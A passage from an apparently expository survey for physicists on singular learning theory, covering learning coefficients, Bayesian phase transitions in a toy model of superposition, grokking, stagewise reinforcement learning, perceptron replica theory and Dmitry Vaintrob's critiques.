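The last term is at most half the first plus $R = \mathrm{tr}(\Xi S_x^{-1}\Xi^{\mathsf T})$ in absolute value. So $nK_n$ lies between one half and three halves of its noise-free value, give or take $R$. The mean of $R$ is the number of inputs times the number of outputs, whatever $n$ is. Changing the loss by a constant factor or adding a bounded amount shifts the free energy by a bounded amount, so the $\lambda\log n$ and $\log\log n$ terms don't change. This argument needs only the volume law, which follows from the singular values for two layers with zero product.

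The shortcut does not work for networks with nonlinear units, where the noise no longer enters through a fixed, finite set of regression coefficients. It also does not give $\lambda$ for deep networks with many outputs. For those, a physicist has to look up Aoyagi's formula, or find the largest flat piece and use the codimension theorem. The formula is easier to interpret in this model than in most, because each piece of the flat set corresponds to the ranks of the matrices and its dimensions can be counted by hand.

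Deep linear networks are useful for measurement mainly as a calibration standard. According to Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, researchers have used Aoyagi's exact values to calibrate the estimator of the local learning coefficient that developmental interpretability relies on. Li and Sompolinsky offer another quantity to measure, the factor $u$, which relates two averages computed from a trained network's activations. Their simulations match the theory, and a heuristic extension of it also predicts the behaviour of ReLU networks of modest depth, provided that the layers are not too narrow.

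## Phase transitions in a toy model of superposition

Aoyagi's formula gives the learning coefficient of a network's best weights. Networks with nonlinear units usually also have worse solutions, where training can stall for a long time, each with its own loss and $\lambda$. For small samples, the posterior may even concentrate around one of these worse solutions.

### Critical sample size

A phase is the region of parameter space around one such solution. In the phase transitions described earlier, the posterior jumps from one phase to another as the sample size $n$ grows.

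Compare a simple region with an accurate one. The simple region's loss is higher by $\Delta L$ and its learning coefficient is lower by $\Delta\lambda$. Leaving out constants, the free-energy formula gives the posterior odds:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{accurate}}}{P_{\text{simple}}} = n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda\,\log n .$$

The two regions are equally probable at the critical sample size $n_c$, where $n_c/\log n_c = \Delta\lambda/\Delta L$. For $\Delta L = 0.01$ and $\Delta\lambda = 2$ the ratio is 200, and $n_c$ is about 1,460.

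To find how sharp the jump is, raise $n$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, so that $\log n$ rises by $\varepsilon$. The log odds then rise by $\varepsilon\,(n\Delta L - \Delta\lambda)$, which at the critical size equals $\varepsilon\,\Delta\lambda\,(\log n_c - 1)$. The odds therefore change by a factor of $e$ when $n$ changes by the fraction

$$\frac{1}{\Delta\lambda\,(\log n_c - 1)} ,$$

which is 8 per cent here, or about 116 samples. The odds go from ten to one for the simple region at $n\approx1{,}185$ to ten to one against it at $n\approx1{,}720$.

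Water boils at a sharp temperature because a kettle holds an enormous number of molecules. In the formula for the width, $\Delta\lambda$ does the work that the number of molecules does in the kettle. The sample size hardly helps, since it enters only through its logarithm. With $\Delta\lambda = 5$ and the same loss difference, the width is under 3 per cent. With $\Delta\lambda = 0.1$ and $\Delta L = 0.0005$, the critical size is again 1,460, but the simple region never holds more than about 60 per cent of the posterior, and the accurate region reaches odds of $e$ to one only at $n\approx3{,}640$. Nobody would call that a jump. (A large difference in the constant terms, such as the robustness in Balasubramanian's forecast, can sharpen a transition between regions with equal $\lambda$.)

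The randomness of the data also affects where the crossing occurs. If the accurate region contains the truth, the log-likelihood ratio between the two best parameters has a variance of about $2\Delta L$ per observation. At 1,460 samples this adds noise with a standard deviation of 5.4 nats to the log odds, enough to move the crossing by some 600 samples in either direction. Each data set has a fairly sharp jump, but the jumps occur at quite different sample sizes, so an average over data sets looks much smoother than any one of them.

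### Six features in two dimensions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this account in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network small enough to analyse by hand. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the toy model in 2022 to study superposition.

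The network compresses an input $x$ with $c$ components into $r$ hidden dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx + b).$$

The main experiment has $c=6$ and $r=2$, which makes 12 weights and 6 biases. Each input has a single non-zero component, chosen at random, whose value $\mu$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is the mean squared reconstruction error.

Each feature $i$ has a column $W_i$ of the weight matrix, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. When feature $i$ has value $\mu$, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu\,W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)$. Two features don't interfere if their arrows are at least 90° apart and the biases aren't positive. If the arrows are closer, a negative bias can remove some of the interference. In the best regular hexagon, for instance, every arrow has length 1.32 and every bias is $-0.62$. The feature's own output is then $1.74\mu-0.62$,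 and its two neighbours stay at zero until $\mu$ exceeds 0.71. The model outputs zero for small values of a feature, but it can represent six features in two dimensions.

Chen and colleagues prove that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient vanishes. A pentagon represents five features and leaves out the sixth, whose arrow can be short and point anywhere as long as its bias is sufficiently negative. In a variant, the sixth feature's bias is $1/12$, the average value of that input, so the network outputs the best constant prediction for it. A square leaves out two features. For six features, Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points, most of them squares in which some outputs are dead or predict a constant.

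| Configuration | Loss | Exact $\lambda$ | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.111 | not known | 5.3 |
| Square, one constant guess | 0.104 | not known | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, one constant guess | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The exact values come from counting flat directions. Rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, and at the hexagon no other direction is flat, so $\lambda = (18-1)/2 = 8.5$. At the pentagon, the ignored arrow and its bias add three flat directions, which lowers $\lambda$ to 7. With the constant guess, these three parameters are no longer free. This is the method of collective coordinates, with a quadratic loss in every direction that isn't flat.

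The method fails for the square. Its neighbouring arrows are exactly at right angles and its biases are exactly zero, so it sits where several kinks of the ReLU meet. The loss has a gradient there but no single matrix of second derivatives. Watanabe's theorem assumes analyticity, so it does not apply as it stands. Even with four features, counting directions gives 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the side from which they are counted.

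### The pentagon gives way to the hexagon

From the table, $\Delta L = 0.02055$ and $\Delta\lambda = 1.5$ for the change from pentagon to hexagon, which would put the crossing at about 445 samples. Chen and colleagues also include the prior, a Gaussian with variance 1, which penalizes a configuration by half its squared distance from the origin. The hexagon's longer arrows and larger biases give it an extra penalty of 2.75 nats, which moves the crossing to 601 samples. The odds should go from ten to one for the pentagon at about 470 samples to ten to one for the hexagon at about 730.

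They then sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a Monte Carlo method, running six chains from random starting points on each of ten data sets at every sample size. They sorted the samples by the number of corners of the polygon that the arrows span and the number of positive biases. The pentagon dominated at sample sizes up to about 600 and the hexagon from about 700. In the smaller cases, the posterior changed from square to pentagon with five features, as predicted. With four features, the square has zero loss and dominated at every sample size.

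The agreement on the critical size is less convincing than it looks. Chen and colleagues write the likelihood as proportional to $e^{-\|x-f(x)\|^2/2}$, but the loss they put into the free-energy formula omits the factor of one half. Including it would move the crossing to about 1,320. Their description of the sampler also includes the half, so either their code omitted it or the prediction is off by a factor of two.

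The prediction also ignores a statistical effect. The pentagon can leave out any of the six features, and the six choices have equal loss but compute different functions. Watanabe's variance condition therefore fails for the pentagon region as a whole, just as it failed for the single sigmoid fitted to a flat-topped hump. On a real sample, the posterior favours the pentagon whose missing feature mattered least in that sample. A rough calculation from the published arrow lengths and biases, using Chen and colleagues' form of the loss, gives the best of the six an advantage of about 5.5 nats over an average one at 600 samples. That is nearly half of the 12 nats that separate the hexagon's fit from the pentagon's, and by itself it would delay the crossing by several hundred samples. The prediction also omits other constants, such as the widths of the wells, which could make the crossing earlier.

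The experiment establishes that the posterior jumps between recognisable configurations, in the predicted direction and at roughly the predicted sample size. Chen and colleagues warn that at sample sizes below 400, many posterior samples lie far from any known critical point, and their classification becomes unreliable. At a sample size of 4,000, the sampler fails. Most chains started in the pentagon with a constant guess and rarely left it, although the hexagon has a much lower free energy.

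### Latent heat and the order of the transition

Physicists would call those stuck chains metastable, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point. Metastability is typical of first-order transitions, in which two distinct phases coexist and the energy jumps by an amount called the latent heat. In a second-order transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation at the Curie temperature, the phases merge continuously and fluctuations grow without limit.

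The control parameter here is $n$, which LaMont and Wiggins treat as an inverse temperature. The average energy in a phase is $L+\lambda/n$, so the latent heat at the critical size is $\Delta L-\Delta\lambda/n_c$. Dividing this by the temperature $1/n_c$ gives $\Delta\lambda\,(\log n_c-1)$, which is the reciprocal of the relative width of the jump. The first example has a latent heat of 12.6 in these units, and a single water molecule absorbs about 13 when it boils. The posterior's transition is therefore about as sharp as the boiling of one molecule, and much less sharp than the boiling of a litre of water, which contains $3\times10^{25}$ molecules.

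The number of corners is a natural order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other. It is a whole number, so it cannot change continuously, but the arrows could in principle move smoothly from one figure to the other. Symmetry gives a further reason to expect a jump. In Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions, a continuous transition requires the symmetries of one phase to be a subset of the symmetries of the other. The pentagon and hexagon don't meet this condition, because rotating by 72 degrees preserves only the pentagon and rotating by 60 degrees preserves only the hexagon.

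Different networks often seem to develop similar internal structures, and some advocates of developmental interpretability have connected this to the universality classes of second-order phase transitions. Near such a transition, very different materials can share the same critical exponents, because fluctuations on all length scales make the microscopic details irrelevant. If learning worked this way, as these advocates hope, one could classify the transitions of a small network and expect to find the same classes in a large one.

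The transitions that the free-energy formula describes are first-order, and they have no growing length scale that could wash out details. A fixed network also has no thermodynamic limit, so nothing in it truly diverges. A spike in the heat capacity would not be evidence of a second-order transition, because a posterior divided between two energies also produces one. In the example with $\Delta\lambda=2$, this division raises the learning capacity of LaMont and Wiggins by about 40 at the critical sample size for a single, noise-free comparison.

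The learning coefficient resembles a critical exponent in that it is a power that depends only on the type of singularity. But quite different models can share it. Watanabe's three-parameter network and the mixture of two exponentials both have $\lambda=3/4$, because their losses have the same form near the truth, and nobody would say that they have developed the same internal structure. Evidence for universal structures in networks has to come from comparing networks. The phase transitions in this theory don't provide it, though continuous transitions may well occur in other limits, for example when the number of parameters grows with the data.

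### What gradient descent does

Chen and colleagues also trained the toy model by stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 samples. They started a first series of runs close to a square, so that the runs would pass through high-loss configurations. They then started a second series of 400 runs from posterior samples at $n=100$.

The loss curves had long plateaus at the losses of the known critical points, with sudden drops between them. The estimated $\lambda$ rose with each drop. One run, for example, went from a square with two constant guesses and a dead output to a square with one constant guess, and then to a pentagon. Only about a quarter of the 30 runs that started from the square made a transition.

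Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that if training moves from one phase to another, the posterior has a transition between the same two phases at some sample size. They find it plausible for all but two of the transitions they saw. The evidence for those two is inconclusive because the predicted crossings occur at very small $n$.

The hypothesis is weaker than it seems. If one ignores the constants, it amounts to the claim that $\lambda$ rises whenever training lowers the loss, because the free energies of two phases cross at some $n$ whenever one has the lower loss and the other the lower $\lambda$ (unless the two values of $\lambda$ are very close). The crossing can also occur where both phases have negligible posterior weight. For instance, training moved from the pentagon to the pentagon with a constant guess. By the formula, the second has more posterior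 weight than the first above about 1,590 samples, but by then each has less than one part in 100 million of the total, because the hexagon dominates.

This test has a stronger version. If the transitions happen in the same order during training as they do in the posterior, then the reduction in loss per unit of added $\lambda$ must fall from one transition to the next, since the posterior makes the transitions with the largest reduction per unit first. The observed sequences have this property, but it would also follow, without any posterior, if gradient descent simply made the largest improvements first. Chen and colleagues point out that deep linear networks behave this way under gradient descent, learning the largest singular values of the target map first.

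The clearest disagreement between the posterior and gradient descent is over the transition they had just verified. With 1,000 samples, their free-energy estimate makes the hexagon more than a thousand times as probable as the pentagon, and the hexagon dominates the sampled posterior. Yet they never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that a barrier may separate the two, or that the move has a very low probability per step. To a physicist, this is the ordinary difference between equilibrium and kinetics. The free energy determines the temperature at which ice is the stable phase of water, but not how long a particular droplet takes to freeze.

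### Later tests: grokking

Some networks fit their training data early but perform badly on new data for a long time, until that performance abruptly improves. Researchers call this grokking, and it usually appears in small networks that learn arithmetic with remainders.

In Arrhenius's law, the rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, hypothesized that the time a network takes to grok likewise depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two solutions. Of 500 networks trained to add modulo 53, only 168 grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the time to grok varied with the free-energy change in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, even the sign of the slope depended on how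 Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

The weak fit isn't surprising, because the rate in Arrhenius's law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in their free energies. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature, but it persists because the barrier between them is high. A free-energy difference alone therefore can't predict a waiting time, and Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating barriers as future work.

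In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) accept the Bayesian jump, which they call first-order, as an account of which solution the posterior prefers, but they do not equate sample size with training time. Grokking happens on a fixed data set, so a growing $n$ cannot drive it.

Two-layer networks with squared activations were trained on addition modulo 53, with 100 random seeds. The estimated $\lambda$ rose to a peak while the networks memorised the training data, then fell as accuracy on new data climbed, even though training accuracy hardly changed. The later, better solution therefore has the lower $\lambda$, which is the reverse of the order in the staircases. If it also has the lower loss on new data, the free-energy formula favours it at every sample size $n$, ignoring constant terms. There is then no critical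 $n$, and grokking on this description is a training transition without a Bayesian antecedent.

Cullen and colleagues' theory supports this ordering less well than their measurements do. For a network with $K$ hidden units that adds modulo $p$, they derive a coefficient of $K(3p-1)/2$ for a typical generalising solution, and at most $pK/2$ for a memorising one. The generalising value is about three times the upper limit for memorising, which is the opposite of the ordering they observed. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. They also note that a trained network may use far fewer than $K$ distinct units, which would lower the generalising value. The experiments do confirm that the final $\lambda$ grows linearly with both $p$ and $K$.

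### Later tests: reinforcement learning

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free-energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. Their energy is the regret, which is the best attainable return minus the return that the agent's policy earns. A policy's posterior weight is proportional to its prior times $e^{-nG_n}$, where $G_n$ is the regret estimated from $n$ recorded episodes. They prove that the free energy still contains the $\lambda\log n$ term if no possible episode does better than the optimal expected return from its starting point. This condition holds in environments without random outcomes if the model contains an optimal policy, but it generally fails in random environments.

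In their experiment, a simulated mouse looks for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In some episodes the cheese is always in the top left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. Training typically passed through three stages:

1. The mouse moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the corner, and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

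The estimated $\lambda$ over 25 networks averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these stages, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. At each transition the regret fell and $\lambda$ rose, as Elliott and colleagues had predicted. If the posterior jumped between the first two stages at 22,000 episodes, the jump would be about a tenth of a per cent wide, so Bayesian transitions in a network of this size could be very sharp. Stopping training in the second stage would leave an agent that seeks the corner instead of the cheese. Elliott and colleagues see a risk for AI safety here, because the posterior can give more weight to a simple policy with the wrong goal than to a complex one with the right goal.

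Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these 25 networks to get as many runs with two transitions as possible, and under some other settings the agent skipped the second stage. In every run the estimated $\lambda$ also drifted down during the third stage while the policy barely changed. Cullen and colleagues saw a similar decline in their networks after the training loss had stopped falling. A physicist might describe both as relaxation at a fixed temperature, in which the system first lowers its energy quickly and then drifts towards the larger volume. That is only an interpretation, and both groups leave open how gradient descent relates to the posterior.

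### A good case for physicists

Anyone who knows first-order transitions needs hardly any new ideas to read the free-energy formula here, and can derive the critical size, the width and the latent heat from it in a few lines. The physics also distinguishes the stable phase from the phase a system is in, a distinction that the early work on training tended to blur.

Counting flat directions is enough to calculate $\lambda$ for the pentagon and the hexagon. For the squares, methods from physics and algebraic geometry both fail because of the kinks in the ReLU. For the proof, Chen and colleagues note that techniques like Balasubramanian's are enough where the loss is quadratic in directions transverse to the flat set, as it is at a single pentagon or hexagon. The case of six competing pentagons requires Nagayasu and Watanabe's method.

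The toy model is also one of the few nonlinear networks for which one can check a measured $\lambda$ against an exact value. The estimates in the table are 6 to 17 per cent too high for the three configurations with known coefficients. For squares with several dead outputs, the standard settings gave negative estimates, which are impossible for a learning coefficient.

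## Learning when parameters grow with the data: the perceptron and its successors

The toy model of superposition has 18 parameters, and its posterior jumped at about 600 samples, whereas large networks often have more weights than training examples. Singular learning theory fixes the number of parameters $d$ and lets the number of samples $n$ grow, so it describes such networks only if its formulas hold long before the limit. Most physicists first meet a different theory of learning, in which $n$ and $d$ go to infinity together at a fixed ratio $\alpha = n/d$. Li and Sompolinsky solved deep linear networks in a limit of this kind. Jumps also happen in such limits, but Watanabe's formula doesn't show them.

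### The thermodynamic limit of learning

A perceptron is a single unit that outputs the sign of $w\cdot x$. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner asked how many random inputs with random labels a perceptron can store. She treated the weights as the degrees of freedom and the data as quenched disorder, and calculated the volume of weights that reproduce every label. This volume shrinks to zero at two examples per weight. Two years later Esther Levin, Naftali Tishby and Sara Solla studied how well layered networks generalise by putting a Gibbs distribution over their weights, with the training error as the energy. In 1992 Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Tishby calculated learning curves for several perceptrons and found that the error of smooth networks falls as an inverse power of the number of examples per weight, while networks with discrete weights can jump from poor to perfect generalisation.

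The ratio $\alpha$ is the natural variable because each label carries limited information. A yes-or-no label carries at most $\log 2$ nats, and identifying one of $2^d$ weight vectors takes $d\log 2$ nats, so learning a rule with $d$ binary weights takes at least $d$ examples.

When $d$ grows with the data, the free energy is of order $d$, but it typically varies between data sets only by about $\sqrt d$. Almost every large data set therefore gives nearly the same free energy per weight, so calculating the mean is enough. Physicists call this property self-averaging. Watanabe's remainder $R_n$ is not self-averaging, since it stays random however large $n$ becomes.

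### A perceptron with binary weights

Let each of the $d$ weights be $+1$ or $-1$. A teacher perceptron with weights $w^*$ labels random Gaussian inputs, and the learner gives equal probability to all weight vectors ("students") that agree with the teacher on all $n$ examples. The overlap $R = w\cdot w^*/d$ is 1 for the teacher and about 0 for a random student. A student and the teacher disagree only on inputs that lie between their two dividing planes, so the student's error rate is $\arccos(R)/\pi$.

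One can estimate by counting when the wrong students die out. The number of students with overlap $R$ is roughly $e^{d\,h((1+R)/2)}$, where $h(p)$ is the entropy in nats of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Each of them survives $n$ examples with probability $(1-\arccos(R)/\pi)^n$. The average number of survivors is therefore

$$\exp\Bigl\{d\Bigl[h\bigl(\tfrac{1+R}2\bigr)+\alpha\log\bigl(1-\tfrac{\arccos R}{\pi}\bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

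When $\alpha$ exceeds 1.448, the square bracket is negative for every $R$ below 1, and almost certainly only the teacher is left. The last students to be eliminated have overlap 0.69 with the teacher, so they are not its near neighbours. They get about a quarter of all inputs wrong, but they last longest because there are $e^{0.43d}$ students at that overlap.

The true threshold is lower, because a few unusual data sets with many survivors inflate the average. This is the annealed approximation again. To find what happens on a typical data set, one has to average $\log Z$, and physicists do that with the replica method. It starts from the identity

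$$\log Z = \lim_{k\to0}\frac{Z^k-1}{k}.$$

For a whole number $k$, $Z^k$ is the partition function of $k$ students that learn from the same data. Averaging over the data makes the students interact, since a data set that suits one student probably suits others like it. The average depends only on the overlaps among the students and the teacher, so the sum over all weight vectors becomes an integral over a few numbers, and for large $d$ the maximum of the integrand dominates. One then assumes that all pairs of students have the same overlap and continues the result from whole $k$ to $k = 0$. In the Bayesian case the teacher is statistically equivalent to another student, so a single overlap $R$ is enough.

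Let $s$ be the logarithm of the number of surviving students, divided by $d$. The replica method gives

$$s = -\tfrac12\hat R(1+R)+\int\!Dz\,\log2\cosh\bigl(\hat R+\sqrt{\hat R}\,z\bigr)-\alpha\int\!Dv\;h\Bigl(\Phi\bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac{R}{1-R}}\,v\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $Dz$ and $Dv$ denote averages over a standard Gaussian variable, $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution, and $R$ and the auxiliary number $\hat R$ take the values at which the expression is stationary. The last integral is the learner's average uncertainty about the next label. At $\alpha = 1.245$ the stationary point is $R = 0.695$ and $\hat R = 1.57$, and the three terms, $-1.33$, $1.82$ and $-0.49$, add up to zero. For larger $\alpha$ the formula would give fewer than one survivor, but the teacher always survives, so it must be the only one left.

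Géza Györgyi published this transition in 1990. Just below 1.245 samples per weight, a surviving student still gets 25.5 per cent of new inputs wrong, and just above it the error is zero. The loss on the next label drops from 0.39 nats to zero, so the free energy per weight has a kink, as at any first-order transition. The poor solution stays metastable up to about 1.49 samples per weight, and a practical algorithm can get stuck there. The derivation is not a proof, and *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist* (Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala, 2026), a teaching introduction, describes the replica method as an approximation. Jean Barbier and colleagues proved in 2019 that the replica formula is correct for Bayesian learning in perceptrons.

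### Why the free-energy formula is silent

Now hold $d$ fixed and let $n$ grow. There are finitely many weight vectors, and the prior gives each a probability of $2^{-d}$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the only one with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ is the teacher. The volume $v(\varepsilon)$ is then the constant $2^{-d}$, which no longer depends on $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda = 0$. The free energy tends to $d\log2$, and all of it belongs to the bounded remainder $R_n$. (Labels without noise also break the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, but the volume argument doesn't need them.)

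For $d = 1{,}000$, this "bounded" term rises from 0 to 693 nats over the first 1,245 samples and then stays constant. The formula is correct but useless, because it applies only after learning is over. The trade-off here is between $n$ and $d$, with no logarithm, whereas in the toy model a jump came from weighing $n\,\Delta L$ against $\Delta\lambda\log n$.

The two theories agree where both apply. For a perceptron with continuous weights, only the direction of the weights matters, and the excess loss grows in proportion to the angle from the teacher. The volume of directions with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ scales as $\varepsilon^{d-1}$, so $\lambda = d-1$. For large $\alpha$ the replica method gives a free energy of about $d(\log\alpha+0.17)$, whose slope in $\log n$ is $d$. This gives $\lambda$ to leading order in $d$ without any analysis of the geometry.

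Although the slopes agree, the free energy is much smaller than $\lambda\log n$. With 1,000 weights and 10,000 samples, $\lambda\log n$ is about 9,200 nats and the free energy is only about 2,500. The remainder contains a term $-d\log d$, which a fixed-$d$ theory treats as a constant. Comparing two models by their $\lambda\log n$ terms alone would therefore be unreliable here.

### Vaintrob's objection

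In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dmitry Vaintrob turns this kind of discrepancy into a general objection. He accepts that a Bayesian picture of learning is useful, and that for any fixed network Watanabe's formula becomes exact once $n$ is large enough. He compares singularities to the harmonic oscillator, which physicists learn a great deal from although most systems are not harmonic oscillators. He objects when researchers measure a thermodynamic quantity in a network, find that it tracks something interesting, and credit a singularity of the loss. He would rather they used physicists' names, such as free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity, for what they measured.

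His first reason is that networks have many parameters, so the asymptotic formula can have an enormous error at finite $n$. In the worst case, removing that error takes a number of samples exponential in some power of the parameter count. His second reason is that the singularity has to be exact. Almost any small change to the loss function destroys it, and the model then behaves like a non-singular one in the limit of infinite data, apart from exact symmetries.

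The second reason holds even for one parameter. In the model $y = w^2x$ with true slope zero, $\lambda$ is $1/4$. If the true slope is 0.01 instead, the best parameters are $w = \pm0.1$, where the loss is quadratic, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and the singular prediction is strictly wrong. But below about $n = 10{,}000$, a slope of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero, and the posterior behaves as if $\lambda$ were $1/4$. A nearby singularity can therefore describe a model well over a wide range of $n$, and the range depends on how near the singularity is. Vaintrob grants this, and asks when a singular approximation exists that is good enough at realistic $n$.

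His answer is never for one case, the approximation of a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones, as in LoRA, a method that fine-tunes large models by training low-rank matrices. The network is linear and its singularities are well understood. In trained networks, he reports, most of the singular values of a weight matrix roughly follow a power law, $s_i \approx i^{-a}$ with $a$ between 0.3 and 0.5. To apply singular learning theory, one sets the small values to zero and assumes that the data have clearly resolved the large ones.

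Roughly, the data resolve the singular value $s_i$ once $ns_i^2$ exceeds a threshold set by the matrix size. With $a = 0.5$, the number of resolved values is then proportional to $n$, so the rank, and with it $\lambda$, is not constant over any range of $n$. Vaintrob leaves most of the mathematics out of the post and mentions ways the conclusion could fail. For example, the singular values outside the power law may be the ones that matter.

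### The mean-field theory of grokking

His other example is modular addition, the standard task for grokking. He relies on a paper that he links to without naming, and his description fits Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). They train networks by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise until the weights reach equilibrium. The weights then follow a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior, where the noise strength $\sigma^2$ corresponds to the assumed noise in the labels.

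Rubin and colleagues study two networks with one hidden layer. The first has $N$ hidden units and learns from a teacher that computes a linear function of $w^*\cdot x$ plus a smaller cubic term. The second uses squared activations and adds two numbers modulo a prime $P$.

With many hidden units, each unit responds to the others only through the network's average output. This is a mean-field theory, like the one that treats each spin in a magnet as if it sat in the average field of the rest. The posterior splits into independent distributions, one per hidden unit, which must together reproduce the average output that determines them. In each unit's energy, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the part of the target that the network still gets wrong pulls them towards the teacher. For the cubic teacher, the energy depends on the overlap $\Phi = w\cdot w^*$ and carries a factor of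 $d$, here the number of inputs, so the overlap concentrates at the minima of the energy.

At first the only minimum is at $\Phi = 0$. As the data increase or the noise falls, two more minima at $\Phi\approx\pm1$ reach the same depth, and some units move there. This reduces the error, which weakens the pull on the remaining units, so the minima stay equally deep over a finite range of data sizes or noise levels. Rubin and colleagues compare the mixture to water vapour compressed at a fixed temperature, where droplets form and the pressure stays constant until all the vapour has condensed. With still more data, every unit aligns with the teacher.

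The theory puts the transition at a definite value of one combination of settings,

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4dN}\approx30.2,$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ sets the prior variance of the output weights. The experiment used 200 networks for each size, starting from $N=700$, $d=150$ and $n=3{,}000$, with $\sigma_a^2 = 8/N$. Inserting these numbers gives $\sigma^2 = 0.18$, and near that value the networks did begin to learn the cubic term. The change grew sharper as Rubin and colleagues scaled the networks up, and the measured distributions of the overlap approached the predicted ones, with visible finite-size errors close to the transition. The smallest networks had about 105,000 input weights, or 35 for every sample. An infinitely wide network that cannot adapt its hidden units would need about half a million samples to learn the cubic term.

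The evidence for modular addition is weaker. In the main text, Rubin and colleagues solve their equations numerically for $P = 401$ and 1,000 hidden units. The mixed phase runs from $\sigma^2\approx0.227$ down to $0.175$, and the remaining error falls by 30 per cent over that range. The networks they trained themselves were on the cubic teacher. For addition, they note that the predicted weights match the cosine pattern that Andrey Gromov had found. They replace sums over data with averages, which removes the gap between training and test error. Their theory therefore explains why what the network learns changes suddenly as the noise or the amount of data varies, but not the long delay that gave grokking its name.

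In the cubic model, the data fix one overlap in each hidden unit, and the other 149 components of its weight vector stay about as spread out as in the prior. The posterior therefore fills a large region of weight space, which a neighbourhood of one singular point describes poorly. Vaintrob concludes that, to first order, the free energy is the number of hidden units times a number of degrees of freedom per unit, which comes from an integral over the distribution of weights and need not be rational. This conclusion is his own, since the paper's main text doesn't calculate the network's free energy, but it follows naturally from the units being nearly independent. The irrational value is a weak argument against the singular-point description, though, because the value has to be rational only in the limit of infinite data. LaMont and Wiggins's learning capacity also takes arbitrary values before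 that limit.

### A network that learns zero

In a second post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026), Vaintrob chose an example that should favour singular learning theory. The network computes $\sum_i a_i\tanh(b_ix)$ with 128 hidden units, and the true function is zero. He took $\lambda$ to be 64 and showed that an estimate at finite $n$ must be much smaller.

The argument expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution of the input. With $b_i$ between $-1$ and 1, the squared size of the $k$-th component falls off roughly as $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$. Only components larger than about $1/n$ affect the posterior, and each adds at most $1/2$ to the measured coefficient. With a million samples, only ten components are that large (only odd $k$ occur), so the estimate can't exceed about 5. Reaching 64 would take at least 128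 components, and so roughly $10^{22}$ samples.

A commenter replied that the true $\lambda$ is far below 64, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction. Vaintrob conceded the point but maintained that it leaves the fundamental issue unchanged. How much it changes is a matter for power counting. (The estimate below is a fresh one and not from the exchange.) The loss is small when the sums $M_j = \sum_i a_ib_i^{2j+1}$ are all below $n^{-1/2}$. Shrinking every $b_i$ by a factor $n^{-\gamma}$ adds $128\gamma$ to the exponent. Each $M_j$ is then already of order $n^{-(2j+1)\gamma}$, and forcing it down the rest of the way adds $\tfrac12-(2j+1)\gamma$ when that is positive. The total is smallest at $\gamma = 1/46$, where it gives

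$$\lambda \le \frac{128}{46}+\sum_{j=0}^{10}\Bigl(\frac12-\frac{2j+1}{46}\Bigr)\approx5.65 .$$

The count of resolved components reaches this value at three or four million samples, which is a lot for 256 weights but not astronomical. Vaintrob's conclusion still holds for wide networks, because $\lambda$ grows roughly as half the square root of the width. With 10,000 hidden units, $\lambda$ is about 50, and by the same count the singular regime begins near $10^{19}$ samples. The result also depends on the activation function. The commenter who had corrected Vaintrob pointed out that $\lambda$ does not depend on the width in a two-layer linear network.

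### Replies from the other side

Watanabe allows for this dispute, since he doubts that layered networks have a thermodynamic limit. He compares them to Bose–Einstein condensation, which is an odd choice because textbooks routinely take the thermodynamic limit of the ideal Bose gas.

The mean-field results show that at least some layered networks have such a limit. These networks have several, depending on how the prior scales with width. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a LessWrong post of 2026, contrasts the two best known. In the neural tangent kernel limit, the weights of a network with $N$ hidden units move by about $1/\sqrt N$ during training and the hidden representation stays fixed, which physicists call lazy learning. In the mean-field limit, the weights move by an amount of order 1 and the network learns features. Cullen and colleagues applied this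 distinction to grokking and took their memorising coefficient from the lazy regime. The learning coefficient doesn't distinguish the two limits, because it is the same for every prior that is positive at the best weights. The prior's width affects only the remainder.

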